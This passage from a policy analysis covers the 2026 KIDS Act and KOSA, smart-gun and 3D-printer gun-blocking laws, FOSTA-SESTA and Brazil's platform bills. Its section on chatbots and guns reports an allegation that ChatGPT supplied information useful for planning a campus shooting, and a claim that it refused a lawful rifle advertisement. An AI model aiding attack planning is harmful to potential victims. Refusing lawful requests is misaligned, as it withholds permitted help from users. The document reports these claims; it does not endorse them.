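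### What the House changed in 2026

The House put its own version of KOSA into a package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), which combines 14 proposals. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in March 2026 with only Republican votes. On 22 June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, announced a compromise, and a week later the House passed it, 267 to 117.

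The House bill has no duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a narrower list of harms. These include threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), while the Senate bill also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The House therefore removed most of the harms that would require an official to decide which ideas make children ill, and kept harms such as threats and drug dealing, which are usually crimes already.

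The compromise also changed three things that matter to outside groups:

- **State laws.** The March version would have overridden many state laws on the same subjects. The new one overrides only those that conflict with it, and keeps state laws that protect minors more strongly.
- **Knowledge of age.** A platform would have duties towards users it "should have known" were minors, as well as those it actually knew were minors. Child safety advocates had wanted this because companies could otherwise accept a child's false birth date.
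- **Encryption.** Negotiators deleted a provision stating that the bill didn't require platforms to weaken security tools such as encryption.

The first change helped bring in Democrats. Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still adopt their own duty of care. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, supported the package as a meaningful step, according to White's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed the new terms on state law and knowledge but still wanted the duty of care.

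The package also covers AI chatbots, which the 2024 Senate bill had not specifically addressed. A chatbot would have to remind minors that it isn't a real person, tell them to take breaks and point them to mental health resources. The company would also have to make sure that conversations didn't promote certain harmful topics. Unlike the reminders, this duty requires somebody to judge content, by deciding when a chatbot has moved from discussing a topic to promoting it. It drew much less attention than the duty of care, and no major group appears to have changed sides over it.

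Taking the duty out did not win over the civil liberties groups. On the day of the vote, the ACLU (2026) wrote to House members urging them to vote no and announcing that it would score the vote. It thanked the committee for reducing the harm to speech and privacy, but argued that platforms would still remove too much. For example, a filter for posts that encourage drinking might delete advice on recovering from addiction because both use the same words.

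Most of the letter was about age checks. The ACLU argued that a company can be sure of meeting a "should have known" standard only by verifying everyone's age, which would shut out adults without identification and discourage others from reading about sensitive subjects. The EFF made the same objection. So the change that pleased child safety advocates gave civil liberties groups a stronger reason to oppose the bill.

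Discretion still explains part of this. Under the "should have known" standard, a regulator or court decides afterwards what a company ought to have known, much as it would decide what had caused harm. But privacy is a separate concern, and even perfectly precise rules on age checks would still intrude on it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, has a broader objection that narrower wording would not resolve. Its legislative director, Carolyn Iodice, said that the government should pursue people who use a service to cause harm and has no power to redesign the places where people speak.

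The opponents on the other side thought the House bill was too weak. Blumenthal declared it "dead in the Senate," according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), and Blackburn also condemned it. State attorneys general, many of whom are suing social media companies under state law, objected too. At a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the law professor Mary Graw Leary said the bill would shield companies from the growing number of lawsuits over harm to children. Cantwell had warned before the vote that the bill might get such cases dismissed.

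The final text only partly supports the senators' warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the text expressly preserves state product liability and other injury law. A court could still find that a state rule obstructs the purposes of the federal law, and a company could tell a jury that it had followed the federal standard. Both would help a defendant, but they fall well short of immunity.

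The bill came closer to failing than the margin suggests. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill needed 256 of the 384 votes cast. If twelve supporters had voted no, opposition from the ACLU and the child safety groups would have defeated it, even though they wanted opposite changes.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA on 5 August 2026 by voice vote, with the duty of care still in it. The bill had 75 co-sponsors. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

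Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, repeated the old fear that the bill could be "weaponized" against LGBTQ young people. He said that the Trump administration's FTC had increased the danger, according to a statement from his office (2026), but he offered to keep working with the sponsors and didn't stop the bill. On the same day, David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, said that the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. The two men have little in common politically. Markey helped write the children's privacy bill that the Senate passed alongside KOSA in 2024.

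The committee dealt with chatbots in separate bills. One would require parental consent for minors' accounts, and another, Markey's, would by default let a chatbot use a minor's personal information for only 30 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than a dozen other organisations supported Markey's bill. Keeping the subjects apart lets a privacy group support one bill while opposing another, which the House package doesn't allow. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew a KOSA amendment on mental health advertising after the committee's leaders asked for a clean bill.

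By early December 2026 neither bill had become law, and neither chamber was known to have voted on the other's version. KOSA was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, and the KIDS Act had passed the House and was waiting for the Senate to take it up. John Thune, the majority leader, had to decide whether KOSA was worth the floor time. Its sponsors had more than enough votes for cloture, but a single senator's objection could force him to go through that process. If the Senate passed KOSA, the bill would still need House approval, and The Record reported in August that some supporters already doubted it could pass before the session ended.

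In June the White House was negotiating with Congress to pass KOSA and other online safety measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected to the deal. It would also have required child safety advocates, who had just spent months protecting state social media laws, to give up state AI laws.

Golin thought the House and Senate were closer to agreement than ever because they had resolved their disputes over state law and over what platforms must know. John Perrino of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that works on internet policy, agreed that the duty of care was the hardest part. He gave the same reason as both sets of critics, which is that someone has to decide what is reasonable, and that can change with each administration. If both bills lapse in January 2027, the sponsors can reintroduce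 KOSA in a Senate with a Democratic majority. Trump's appointees will still run the FTC, however, and Democrats will have to decide whether to give them the power that Markey fears.

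## Gun rights groups and safety controls built into products

Rocky Mountain Gun Owners fought Colorado's SB 25-086, a social media bill, over one definition in it. When a bill requires a safety control in a gun, or in a machine that can make one, gun rights groups are involved from the start. They usually object to the requirement more than to the device, because they expect an optional feature to become mandatory. A 2002 New Jersey law gave them good reason to expect this.

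### How New Jersey kept smart guns out of the shops

A personalised or "smart" gun fires only for an authorised user. It may, for example, read a fingerprint or check for a radio signal from a watch. Supporters hope such guns will prevent accidental shootings by young children, suicides by teenagers using a parent's gun, and crimes with stolen guns.

Nobody was selling personalised handguns, or smart guns, when New Jersey enacted its Childproof Handgun Law in December 2002, so legislators made its sales restrictions depend on when such guns became available. The state attorney general had to report every six months on whether they were on the market. They would count as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States. About three years later, New Jersey dealers would be allowed to sell only personalised handguns, apart from antiques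 and guns for the police.

The first company to make a working smart gun could therefore expect to have a state's handgun market almost to itself. But anyone who disliked the idea also had a reason to prevent the first sale, whichever state it happened in.

In early 2014 Armatix, a German company, tried to sell the iP1, a small-calibre pistol that fired only within about ten inches of a matching wristwatch. A gun shop near Los Angeles displayed the pistol and then, after an outcry from gun owners, denied ever agreeing to sell it. Andy Raymond, who ran a gun shop in Maryland, announced that he would stock it, saying customers should have the choice. He received death threats and backed out almost at once.

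Dealers had little reason to resist this pressure. One expensive pistol would bring in few sales, while angry regulars could take all their business elsewhere. Gun owners had already boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, after it agreed with the Clinton administration to safety measures that included developing smart guns. Its British owner sold the company the next year at a heavy loss. Opponents of the iP1 had no single place where they could block the pistol, so they had to stop every dealer in the country from selling it. They succeeded because so few dealers wanted to sell it in the first place.

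The National Rifle Association (NRA) and the National Shooting Sports Foundation both said that they opposed laws requiring smart guns, not the guns themselves. The people threatening dealers did not make this distinction. It also made little difference under New Jersey's law, because the first voluntary sale of a smart gun would lead to the requirement.

The iP1 would not have started the countdown, because New Jersey's acting attorney general concluded in November 2014 that the pistol didn't meet the law's definition. Anyone could fire it while it was close enough to the watch. Gun owners had acted on what they expected officials to do with the law, much as Colorado gun owners did in 2025.

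Some gun control advocates also disliked smart guns. The Violence Policy Center, a research and advocacy group, argued that people who would otherwise not own a gun might buy one advertised as safe. Smart guns also don't stop authorised users from firing them, and most people who kill themselves with guns are adults. Other advocates disagreed, and the Brady Center, another gun control group, went to court in 2014 to make New Jersey publish its overdue reports. The Violence Policy Center took no part in the pressure on dealers, but its doubts divided the groups that might have defended the dealers.

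Loretta Weinberg, the state senator behind the 2002 law, offered in 2014 to seek its repeal if the NRA would promise not to obstruct smart guns. The NRA didn't accept. Governor Chris Christie later rejected a replacement bill, and his successor, Phil Murphy, signed one in July 2019. Under the new law, once a state commission has approved a smart handgun model, every dealer in the state must offer at least one approved model. Dealers can still sell other guns, so the first sale of a smart gun no longer threatens the supply of ordinary ones.

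The original requirement never applied to any handgun in more than sixteen years. It probably delayed the product it was supposed to promote, although Armatix had other problems. Armatix's iP1 pistol and its watch cost about $1,800 together, and in 2017 a hacker fired the pistol without the watch using a few cheap magnets.

### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

A newer kind of law puts the control in the machine that makes the gun. New York enacted the first in May 2026. The law directs a panel of experts to write standards for software that rejects any design too similar to those in a digital library of gun parts, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). New 3D printers must include the software from 2029, or later if the panel finds it isn't yet feasible.

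California's version was Assembly Bill 2047, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026 on behalf of Everytown for Gun Safety, a national gun control group. Her office's announcement, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026), justified the bill with Everytown's data from twenty cities, where recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. Such a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a low starting number. According to federal figures, most of the homemade guns that police recover come from mail-order kits and unfinished parts.

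To 3D print an object, a user starts with a file that describes its shape. A program called a slicer divides the shape into horizontal layers and turns them into instructions for the printer. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, then carries out the instructions.

The June version of the bill gave 3D printer manufacturers two main ways to add a check for guns and gun parts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The firmware could examine all incoming instructions and refuse any that would produce a gun, a frame or receiver, or a part that turns a pistol into a machine gun. Or the printer could accept instructions from only one approved slicer, which would check the shape first. The software would have to recognise gun designs commonly shared online and modified versions of them. From December 2029, nobody could have sold ordinary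 customers in California a new printer without the technology, and each violation could have carried a penalty of up to $25,000. Disabling the technology to make guns would have been a crime.

The main technical weakness is that a part's shape doesn't show what it will be used for. Samuel McBride, who manages a workshop at the Hollywood studio Legacy Effects, printed a trigger that operates a mechanical hand. He doubted that a person or a computer could tell from the trigger alone what he meant to do with it. A determined gun maker can also get around the controls by altering a design, printing it in pieces or using an older printer. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports the laws in both states but told the Associated Press that the technology is "not going to work."

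Looser matching would catch more altered gun parts, but it would also block more harmless objects, which are far more common. Suppose one in 10,000 print jobs is a gun part, and the software catches 95 percent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would correctly block 95 and wrongly block 9,999, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked jobs would be a gun part. These rates are invented, but at any plausible rates most blocked jobs would still be harmless unless false alarms were extremely rare.

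Supporters have two good replies. First, Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, said the method is mature and ready for this use, although his company could profit from a requirement. Second, the software doesn't need to stop everyone. In February 2026, San Jose police arrested a teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Even an imperfect check might deter a teenager who downloads a popular design and lacks the skill to change it. The bill barred the state from demanding that the software catch every gun.

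### Who opposed the California bill

The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists 34 opponents and 17 supporters. Only three of the opponents were gun groups: the NRA's lobbying arm, the California Rifle & Pistol Association and Gun Owners of California. The others included the ACLU's California lobbying organisation, the EFF, the San Diego branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, several aerospace firms and community workshops where hobbyists share printers. The supporters included police chiefs, emergency doctors and a teachers' union.

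The California Rifle & Pistol Association argued that criminals would get around the software or buy printers in other states, while lawful users would pay more for their printers. It also raised the right to bear arms, but the Judiciary Committee's staff considered that objection weak because the bill regulated printers, and California already bans people without a manufacturer's licence from printing guns.

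Digital rights groups objected that owners would lose control of a general-purpose machine. The EFF argued that the ban on disabling the software would in effect criminalise independent open-source firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. By June the bill made disabling the software a crime only for people who intended to make guns or help others make them illegally, which answered much of the EFF's complaint. But the owner of a printer that accepts only one approved slicer still couldn't use any other, whatever they wanted to print. This probably explains why iFixit and Repair.org, which campaign for people's right to repair their own equipment, joined the opposition.

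By July an organised coalition had formed against the bill. *California Gets Pushback on Proposed 3D Printer Restrictions From Unexpected Place* (Knighton, 2026) quotes a news report that listed the coalition's members as civil liberties groups, technology companies, printing enthusiasts and Hollywood effects studios, and mentioned no gun groups. The coalition's leader, David Tobin, said the fight was "not over whether ghost guns are dangerous." Few gun rights campaigners would open with that statement, but it suited Democratic legislators. The coalition and gun rights groups could therefore oppose the bill without agreeing on an argument.

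The prop makers had already won an exemption for printers "manufactured for and sold exclusively to" studios. They remained opposed, probably because the exemption wouldn't help a studio that buys the same printers as everyone else. The aerospace exemption had a similar limit.

### What passed

The Assembly had passed the stricter bill on 26 May by 58 votes to 19. The bill needed 41 votes, so opponents would have had to win over 18 supporters, compared with the three that the gun group had needed to win over in Colorado.

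In August the bill went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state, and came out much weaker. *California Amends 3D Printer Bill to Shield Swing District Lawmakers* (Knighton, 2026) quotes the trade site VoxelMatters, which reported that nearly all the original requirements had changed. The amended bill requires the state's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting on 1 July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. If it has, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations. If ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

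On 31 August, the Senate approved the final text by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18 (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Everytown's statement, reposted in Dbt2's *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (2026), described the law as requiring consumer printers to block gun parts. That describes the bill Everytown proposed, but under the amended text, any state rules depend on ASTM acting first.

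It isn't clear who was responsible for the change. In a headline on the gun rights site Bearing Arms, Knighton attributed it to a wish to protect legislators in closely contested districts. That is plausible in an election year, but the stricter bill had already passed the Assembly easily, and the final version passed there by only a slightly larger margin. Cost and doubts about the technology are equally good explanations. Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, a report in the 3D printing press, thought the final version avoided the technical problems by replacing them with a waiting period. The gun groups got most of what they wanted, but they probably had the least influence on the amendment, since they had no votes to offer Democrats in return.

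California's law now resembles New Jersey's old one, because an outside event must happen before the state does anything more. That event was a sale in New Jersey and is the creation of a standard in California, where opponents have to prevent it only until July 2029. Volunteer committees that include manufacturers write ASTM's standards, and the manufacturers can argue against a standard or decline to work on one. But if New York goes ahead with its requirement, companies selling printers there may prefer a common standard to one written by a state panel.

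### What AI systems may say about guns

In 2026 gun control groups also began asking AI companies to control what chatbots say about firearms. Members of the House Gun Violence Prevention Task Force had already written to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on 4 June (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force Press AI*, 2026). Everytown's report *Artificially Assisted Gun Violence*, published in late September, discussed a former Florida State University student accused of using a chatbot to plan a shooting that killed two people.

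Everytown wanted chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and also to give more weight to "vetted or evidence-informed information" from credible sources. *Putting a Thumb on One Side of the Debate* (Huffman, 2026) quotes its recommendations, under which chatbots would explain safe storage to new gun owners, tell worried relatives how to ask a court to remove someone's guns, and describe alternatives to guns for defending a home.

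Gun rights commentators objected mostly to this second part. Huffman, a gun blogger, thought the report had some good content but went too far. Another commentator, whom Huffman cited, complained that Everytown wanted chatbots to send people to its own paid training. Knighton (2026) made the wider complaint in his headline, *Gun Control Groups Want to Decide What AI Can Tell You About Firearms*. This complaint resembles the argument over the Kids Online Safety Act, except that a company would make the decisions instead of an official, on the advice of a group that gun owners regard as an opponent.

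Some commentators thought that OpenAI had already given in. AmmoLand, a gun news site, said that ChatGPT refused on 29 September to help write a rifle advertisement, one day after Everytown's report, though it had helped with an ammunition advertisement five days earlier (*ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report*, 2026, reposted by JPFO). OpenAI's updated commerce policy, which excludes guns and ammunition from its shopping features, was also dated 29 September. The timing is weak evidence that Everytown caused the change, because chatbots can answer similar requests differently, companies rarely rewrite a policy overnight, and OpenAI was already under pressure from legislators and from a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general.

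The Florida lawsuit suggests that some gun rights supporters also want these limits. James Uthmeier, the Republican attorney general who brought it, supports gun rights. His complaint alleges that ChatGPT provided information about past mass shootings, the lethality of weapons and the times when a campus was most vulnerable, according to Talk 1200's *AI Report* (2026). He and Everytown want much the same limits on instructions for an attack, but they would probably disagree about a chatbot that recommends alternatives to owning a gun.

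The most detailed demands came on 3 December, when Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they asked for five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to explain how to modify guns illegally, buy them without a background check or build untraceable ones. If a user showed interest in guns together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would switch to a crisis mode that the user couldn't escape by calling the conversation role play. People would review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. Companies would publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them.

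Gun rights groups have their strongest case against part of the first safeguard. Many states let private sellers sell a gun without a background check, and federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a serial number. A chatbot that refused to discuss either would withhold information about lawful conduct from users in those states. A company could vary the chatbot's answers by state, but would probably find it easier to apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. The other safeguards affect privacy more than gun rights, and the EFF or the ACLU would probably object to them before the NRA did.

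Gun owners may also have a reason to side with AI companies. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their products. A Bearing Arms commentary (2026) on a planned lawsuit over a shooting said there was a strong argument that planning a crime with a chatbot is misuse for which the developer shouldn't be responsible. But it also said that selling a product is very different from advising someone on how to carry out a mass shooting. If a court or legislature made AI companies liable for such crimes, gun makers could reasonably worry that people would cite the precedent against them.

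So far, only commentators have expressed these views. No major gun rights group, including the NRA and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, appears to have announced a position on any bill that regulates chatbots or frontier AI. The closest example is the opposition to AB 2047, which would have required software to judge what a user was making. Everytown and the prosecutors have so far addressed their requests to companies, so gun groups have had no bill provision to oppose or vote on which to rate legislators. That could change in 2027. Knighton (2026) reported in November, in *Everytown's Agenda After Midterm Includes Focus on AI Chatbots*, that chatbots were among Everytown's priorities after the election.

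## Religious organisations as backers and blockers

It is harder to predict which side religious organisations will take on a technology bill than which side a gun rights group will take on a gun bill. In 2018 conservative Christian groups helped pass an American law that exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution over some of what their users post. In 2023 evangelical legislators in Brazil helped stop a bill that would also have made platforms answer for users' posts, because they expected platforms to delete lawful posts out of caution. The American law carried the same risk, but the lawful posts most likely to be deleted were sex workers' rather than churches'.

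### How Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Three women sued Backpage, a classified advertising site, because traffickers had sold them through its adult ads when they were minors. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that section 230 blocked the suit even if Backpage had designed its site to make trafficking easier. The judges wrote that the remedy was legislation.

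Members of Congress responded with two bills. Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, who later co-wrote KOSA, introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA). Congress eventually combined them.

The Faith & Freedom Coalition, which mobilises conservative Christian voters, counted the bill among its "top legislative priorities" (*Faith & Freedom Celebrates Passage*, 2018). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which clergy founded in the 1960s to campaign against pornography, also lobbied for it, as did the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (CATW), a feminist organisation. CATW (2018) valued the right the law gave victims to sue websites for damages. Feminists and religious conservatives rarely campaign together,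 but these groups all regard prostitution itself as exploitation, so they had little reason to mind that the law would also affect sites where adults sold sex by choice.

The supporters nearly lost victims' right to sue, the part of the bill they cared about most. In December 2017 the House Judiciary Committee approved a version that removed it but created a new federal crime of running a website with intent to promote prostitution. Shared Hope International (2018), an anti-trafficking organisation, and its allies told Congress that this version was not the remedy they had asked for. Other groups preferred it. Baker (2018), in *Coalition Letter in Opposition to FOSTA-SESTA*, wrote on behalf of several organisations that the committee had found a way to help prosecutors and victims without discouraging responsible websites from fighting trafficking.

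House leaders sided with the anti-trafficking groups and allowed a floor amendment by Mimi Walters, a California Republican, that added the Senate bill's language, including the right to sue. C-Fam's *Despite Big Tech Resistance U.S. House Passes Bill to Allow Prosecution* quotes Mary Mazzio, who made a documentary about the Backpage lawsuits, calling the amendment "crucial." The House passed the combined bill on 27 February 2018 by 388 votes to 25. The anti-trafficking groups had more leverage over the bill's terms than most supporters do, because legislators could hardly pass a bill for trafficking victims while the victims' advocates denounced it.

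Industry was divided over the Senate bill. Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sell mainly to businesses and host few public posts, backed it early, as did the film and television company 21st Century Fox. The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed it until November 2017. By then the sponsors had narrowed the conduct that would make a site liable and tied state prosecutions to the federal standard. Facebook also endorsed the bill.

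These companies are the most obvious candidates for Yandle's bootleggers, though they gained less directly than a liquor smuggler would. Film studios had fought for years to make platforms responsible for pirated films, but section 230 has never covered copyright, so the bill did nothing about piracy. The studios probably wanted a precedent and a defeat for Google. Facebook was under attack in Congress that autumn over Russian political advertising and had reason to look cooperative. It could also afford extra moderators and lawyers more easily than its smaller rivals.

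Sex workers' organisations opposed the bill, along with the ACLU and the EFF. Many sex workers used advertising sites to check clients before meeting them and to warn each other about violent ones. They expected the sites to close, since a platform can't easily tell an advertisement for a trafficking victim from one for an adult working independently. Shortly before the House vote, the Justice Department warned that part of the bill would make trafficking cases harder to prove.

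Supporters mainly worried that the Senate would amend the bill, because any change would have sent it back to the House. A National Center on Sexual Exploitation official claimed that "even seemingly beneficial amendments" were meant to kill the bill. Senators risked far more by opposing a bill against child trafficking than by ignoring sex workers. They rejected Ron Wyden's proposal to protect platforms that moderate posts, and passed the bill by 97 votes to 2 on 21 March. Wyden and Rand Paul voted no, as they would on KOSA six years later.

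### What the law did

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that older laws had worked well. No court had yet awarded a victim damages under the new provision.

The New Republic compared this record with what the law's supporters had promised. Senator John McCain had called it "disgraceful" that existing law shielded Backpage from liability. He was right about lawsuits by victims, as the 2016 ruling showed, but section 230 has never protected a website from federal criminal charges. Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, and prosecutors relied on older laws.

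Supporters can reasonably answer that a law may work by scaring people out of a business. Many operators moved their sites overseas, but the GAO linked this to both the Backpage seizure and the new law, which came in the same month. The move also made it harder for American investigators to gather evidence. Advocates for sex workers felt the GAO's report had proved them right, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). The GAO's figures support them on the law's limited use in court, but prosecution counts don't measure harm to sex workers.

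### Brazil's "fake news" bill

Brazilians know Bill 2630 of 2020 (PL 2630) as the "fake news" bill, though by 2023 it covered much more than false news. It would have applied to social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil. These companies would have had a duty of care to act against a list of crimes that included attacks on democracy, terrorism, racism and crimes against children. They would also have become liable for unlawful posts they were paid to promote, and would have had to pay news publishers.

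The Senate passed an early version of the bill in 2020, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, didn't take it up in earnest until 2023, after a mob had stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace on 8 January and there had been a series of attacks in schools. On 25 April the Chamber voted 238 to 192 to fast-track the bill to the floor. Medeiros (2023) reported in the newspaper Correio Braziliense that Orlando Silva, the Communist deputy responsible for the text, thought conservative caucuses had become willing to read it, even though many of their members voted no.

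The evangelical caucus, a cross-party group of deputies and senators, feared that the bill would censor preaching. Deltan Dallagnol, a deputy and former prosecutor, posted a list of Bible verses that he thought platforms might ban, including passages that condemn homosexuality, tell wives to submit to their husbands and approve the physical punishment of children. Eli Borges, the caucus's president, agreed that preachers wouldn't be able to use some verses on social media if the bill passed unchanged, according to the evangelical outlet CPAD News.

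The bill contained no such ban. Crusoé's *Comprova*, a fact-check, found that the text expressly protected religious freedom and that Silva had removed the word "discrimination" to meet the caucus's demands. But the fear had some basis, because in 2019 the Supreme Court had extended Brazil's racism law to homophobia, while leaving preachers free to condemn homosexuality as long as they did not incite hatred. Under PL 2630, platforms would have had to decide when a sermon crossed that line, which raised the same worry about cautious companies as KOSA does.

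As with KOSA, much of the dispute was about who would enforce the duty. An earlier draft had created a supervisory body, and Borges's caucus was among the most active in getting it removed, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers the Brazilian Congress. The Internet Steering Committee would still have set guidelines, and the caucus objected to this too because it thought the government would have too much power. In Congresso em Foco's *Evangélicos não devem temer PL das Fake News*, the committee's coordinator, Renata Mielli, considered the fear unfounded. Government appointees hold only nine of the committee's 21 seats, and the others go to business, civil society and researchers. Still, by removing the supervisory body, Silva had left legislators unsure who would eventually apply the law, which was unlikely to reassure people who distrusted the enforcer.

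Some caucus members also had a personal interest because they were under investigation for spreading false news, according to Congresso em Foco's *Bancada evangélica critica participação do CGI no PL das Fake News*. Other evangelicals disagreed with the caucus. Brasil de Fato's *O PL das fake news não penaliza os valores cristãos* (2023) reported that some church leaders planned to talk to legislators and the press in Brasília on 2 May, the day of the vote.

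That day, leaders of the evangelical, Catholic and gun caucuses gathered in the Chamber to oppose the bill, and Silva asked the speaker, Arthur Lira, to take it off the agenda. Silva said the next day that most deputies were conservative and that the bill could not pass without conservative votes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Para relator, PL das Fake News só passa se conservadores apoiarem*. The bill would have failed if 24 deputies who had backed the fast-track motion had switched sides and everyone else had voted the same way. Some of those backers were conservatives who had agreed only to hold a vote, so the evangelical caucus and its allies could plausibly have persuaded 24 to switch.

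The record of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies shows that a deputy who opposed the bill thanked the gun, farm, evangelical and Catholic caucuses by name. He also claimed that the government had feared defeat. As in Colorado, the chamber never held the vote that would have shown whether the bill had enough support.

Religion may not have been the only motive. Sóstenes Cavalcante, a former president of the evangelical caucus, told the Chamber that the pressure had been aimed at its speaker, Lira, according to Congresso em Foco's *Pressão de evangélicos sobre PL das Fake News foi recado para Lira*. Cavalcante may have been exaggerating his caucus's power over Lira. If he was right, the bill was caught up in an unrelated quarrel, and no change to its wording would have satisfied all its opponents.

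Google and Telegram also campaigned against the bill. On 1 May, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to an article arguing that the bill would increase confusion about what was true. The justice ministry threatened to fine the company a million reais an hour unless it labelled the material as advertising, and Google took the link down. On 9 May, Telegram told its Brazilian users that the bill would end free speech, and a Supreme Court judge ordered it to retract the message. Silva had withdrawn the bill before Telegram sent the message, so the message cannot have caused the postponement.

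Google's influence is harder to judge. *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, a Getulio Vargas Foundation study of the online debate, found that the companies' stance encouraged more people to speak up for the bill. Even so, by the afternoon of 2 May the pro-government side was getting about 91 percent fewer interactions than the right. This suggests that the bill's supporters were losing the public argument, though online reactions don't show how deputies would have voted.

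Evangelical legislators stopped Congress from passing PL 2630, which the Chamber never voted on, but they won less than it seemed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms could be liable for failing to act against several kinds of serious illegal content, even without a court order to remove it. These included incitement to discrimination on the basis of sexuality, a category that covered speech the legislators were worried about.

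### The child protection law of 2025

Brazil passed a law on children's online safety in September 2025, under the same president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Alessandro Vieira, the senator who introduced it, had also introduced PL 2630. The bill moved quickly after 6 August, when a YouTuber known as Felca posted a widely watched video about people who sexualise children online for profit. Two weeks later the Chamber approved it without recording individual votes.

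Jadyel Alencar, who handled the bill in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, belonged to Republicanos, a party with close ties to the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, one of the country's largest evangelical churches. Damares Alves, an evangelical pastor and senator who had been a minister under Jair Bolsonaro, also supported the bill. Some deputies on the right still called it censorship.

| | PL 2630 (withdrawn in 2023) | Child protection law (2025) |
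|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Very large platforms, for users of all ages | Services that minors are likely to use |
| Main duties | Act against listed crimes, including racism and attacks on democracy; pay news publishers | Check ages, link accounts of under-16s to a parent, keep paid random rewards out of children's games, remove material that sexually exploits children |
| Usual trigger for removing a post | The platform's own judgement under a duty of care | A report from a victim, a parent, a prosecutor or a child protection group |
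| Enforcer | Unsettled after Silva removed the supervisory body | The national data protection authority |

The 2025 law seems to have passed where the 2023 bill failed because of its subject, not its enforcer. The data protection authority, which enforces the law, is a federal agency whose directors the president nominates, so deputies who feared government control in 2023 had at least as much reason to fear it in 2025. But rules on age checks or games do little to restrict preachers. The law does leave room for judgement, since platforms must also take reasonable steps to protect minors from content such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm, but nobody made a convincing case that this threatened the Bible.

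There are other explanations. Felca's video made opposition politically risky, and legislators on the right had won limits on who could demand that a platform remove a post. Cavalcante's quarrel with Lira was no longer an obstacle, because Lira had stopped being speaker. Two laws are too few to show which of these causes mattered. But FOSTA-SESTA suggests that religious groups object much less to platforms removing too many posts when the posts aren't their own. American conservatives split over KOSA in a similar way, with Focus on the Family concerned about what children see and Students for Life Action about what anti-abortion groups could post.

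### What religious bodies ask of AI law

Religious leaders have been much more specific about the aims of AI law than about which bills would achieve them. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) he called for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. In August he told a network of Catholic legislators that their task was to guide innovation, not hinder it. *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) lists protecting users from exploitation, preserving privacy and requiring transparency among the aims of good legislation. He also wanted oversight to ensure that no single ideology dictated the values in AI systems, a concern familiar to Brazil's evangelical caucus.

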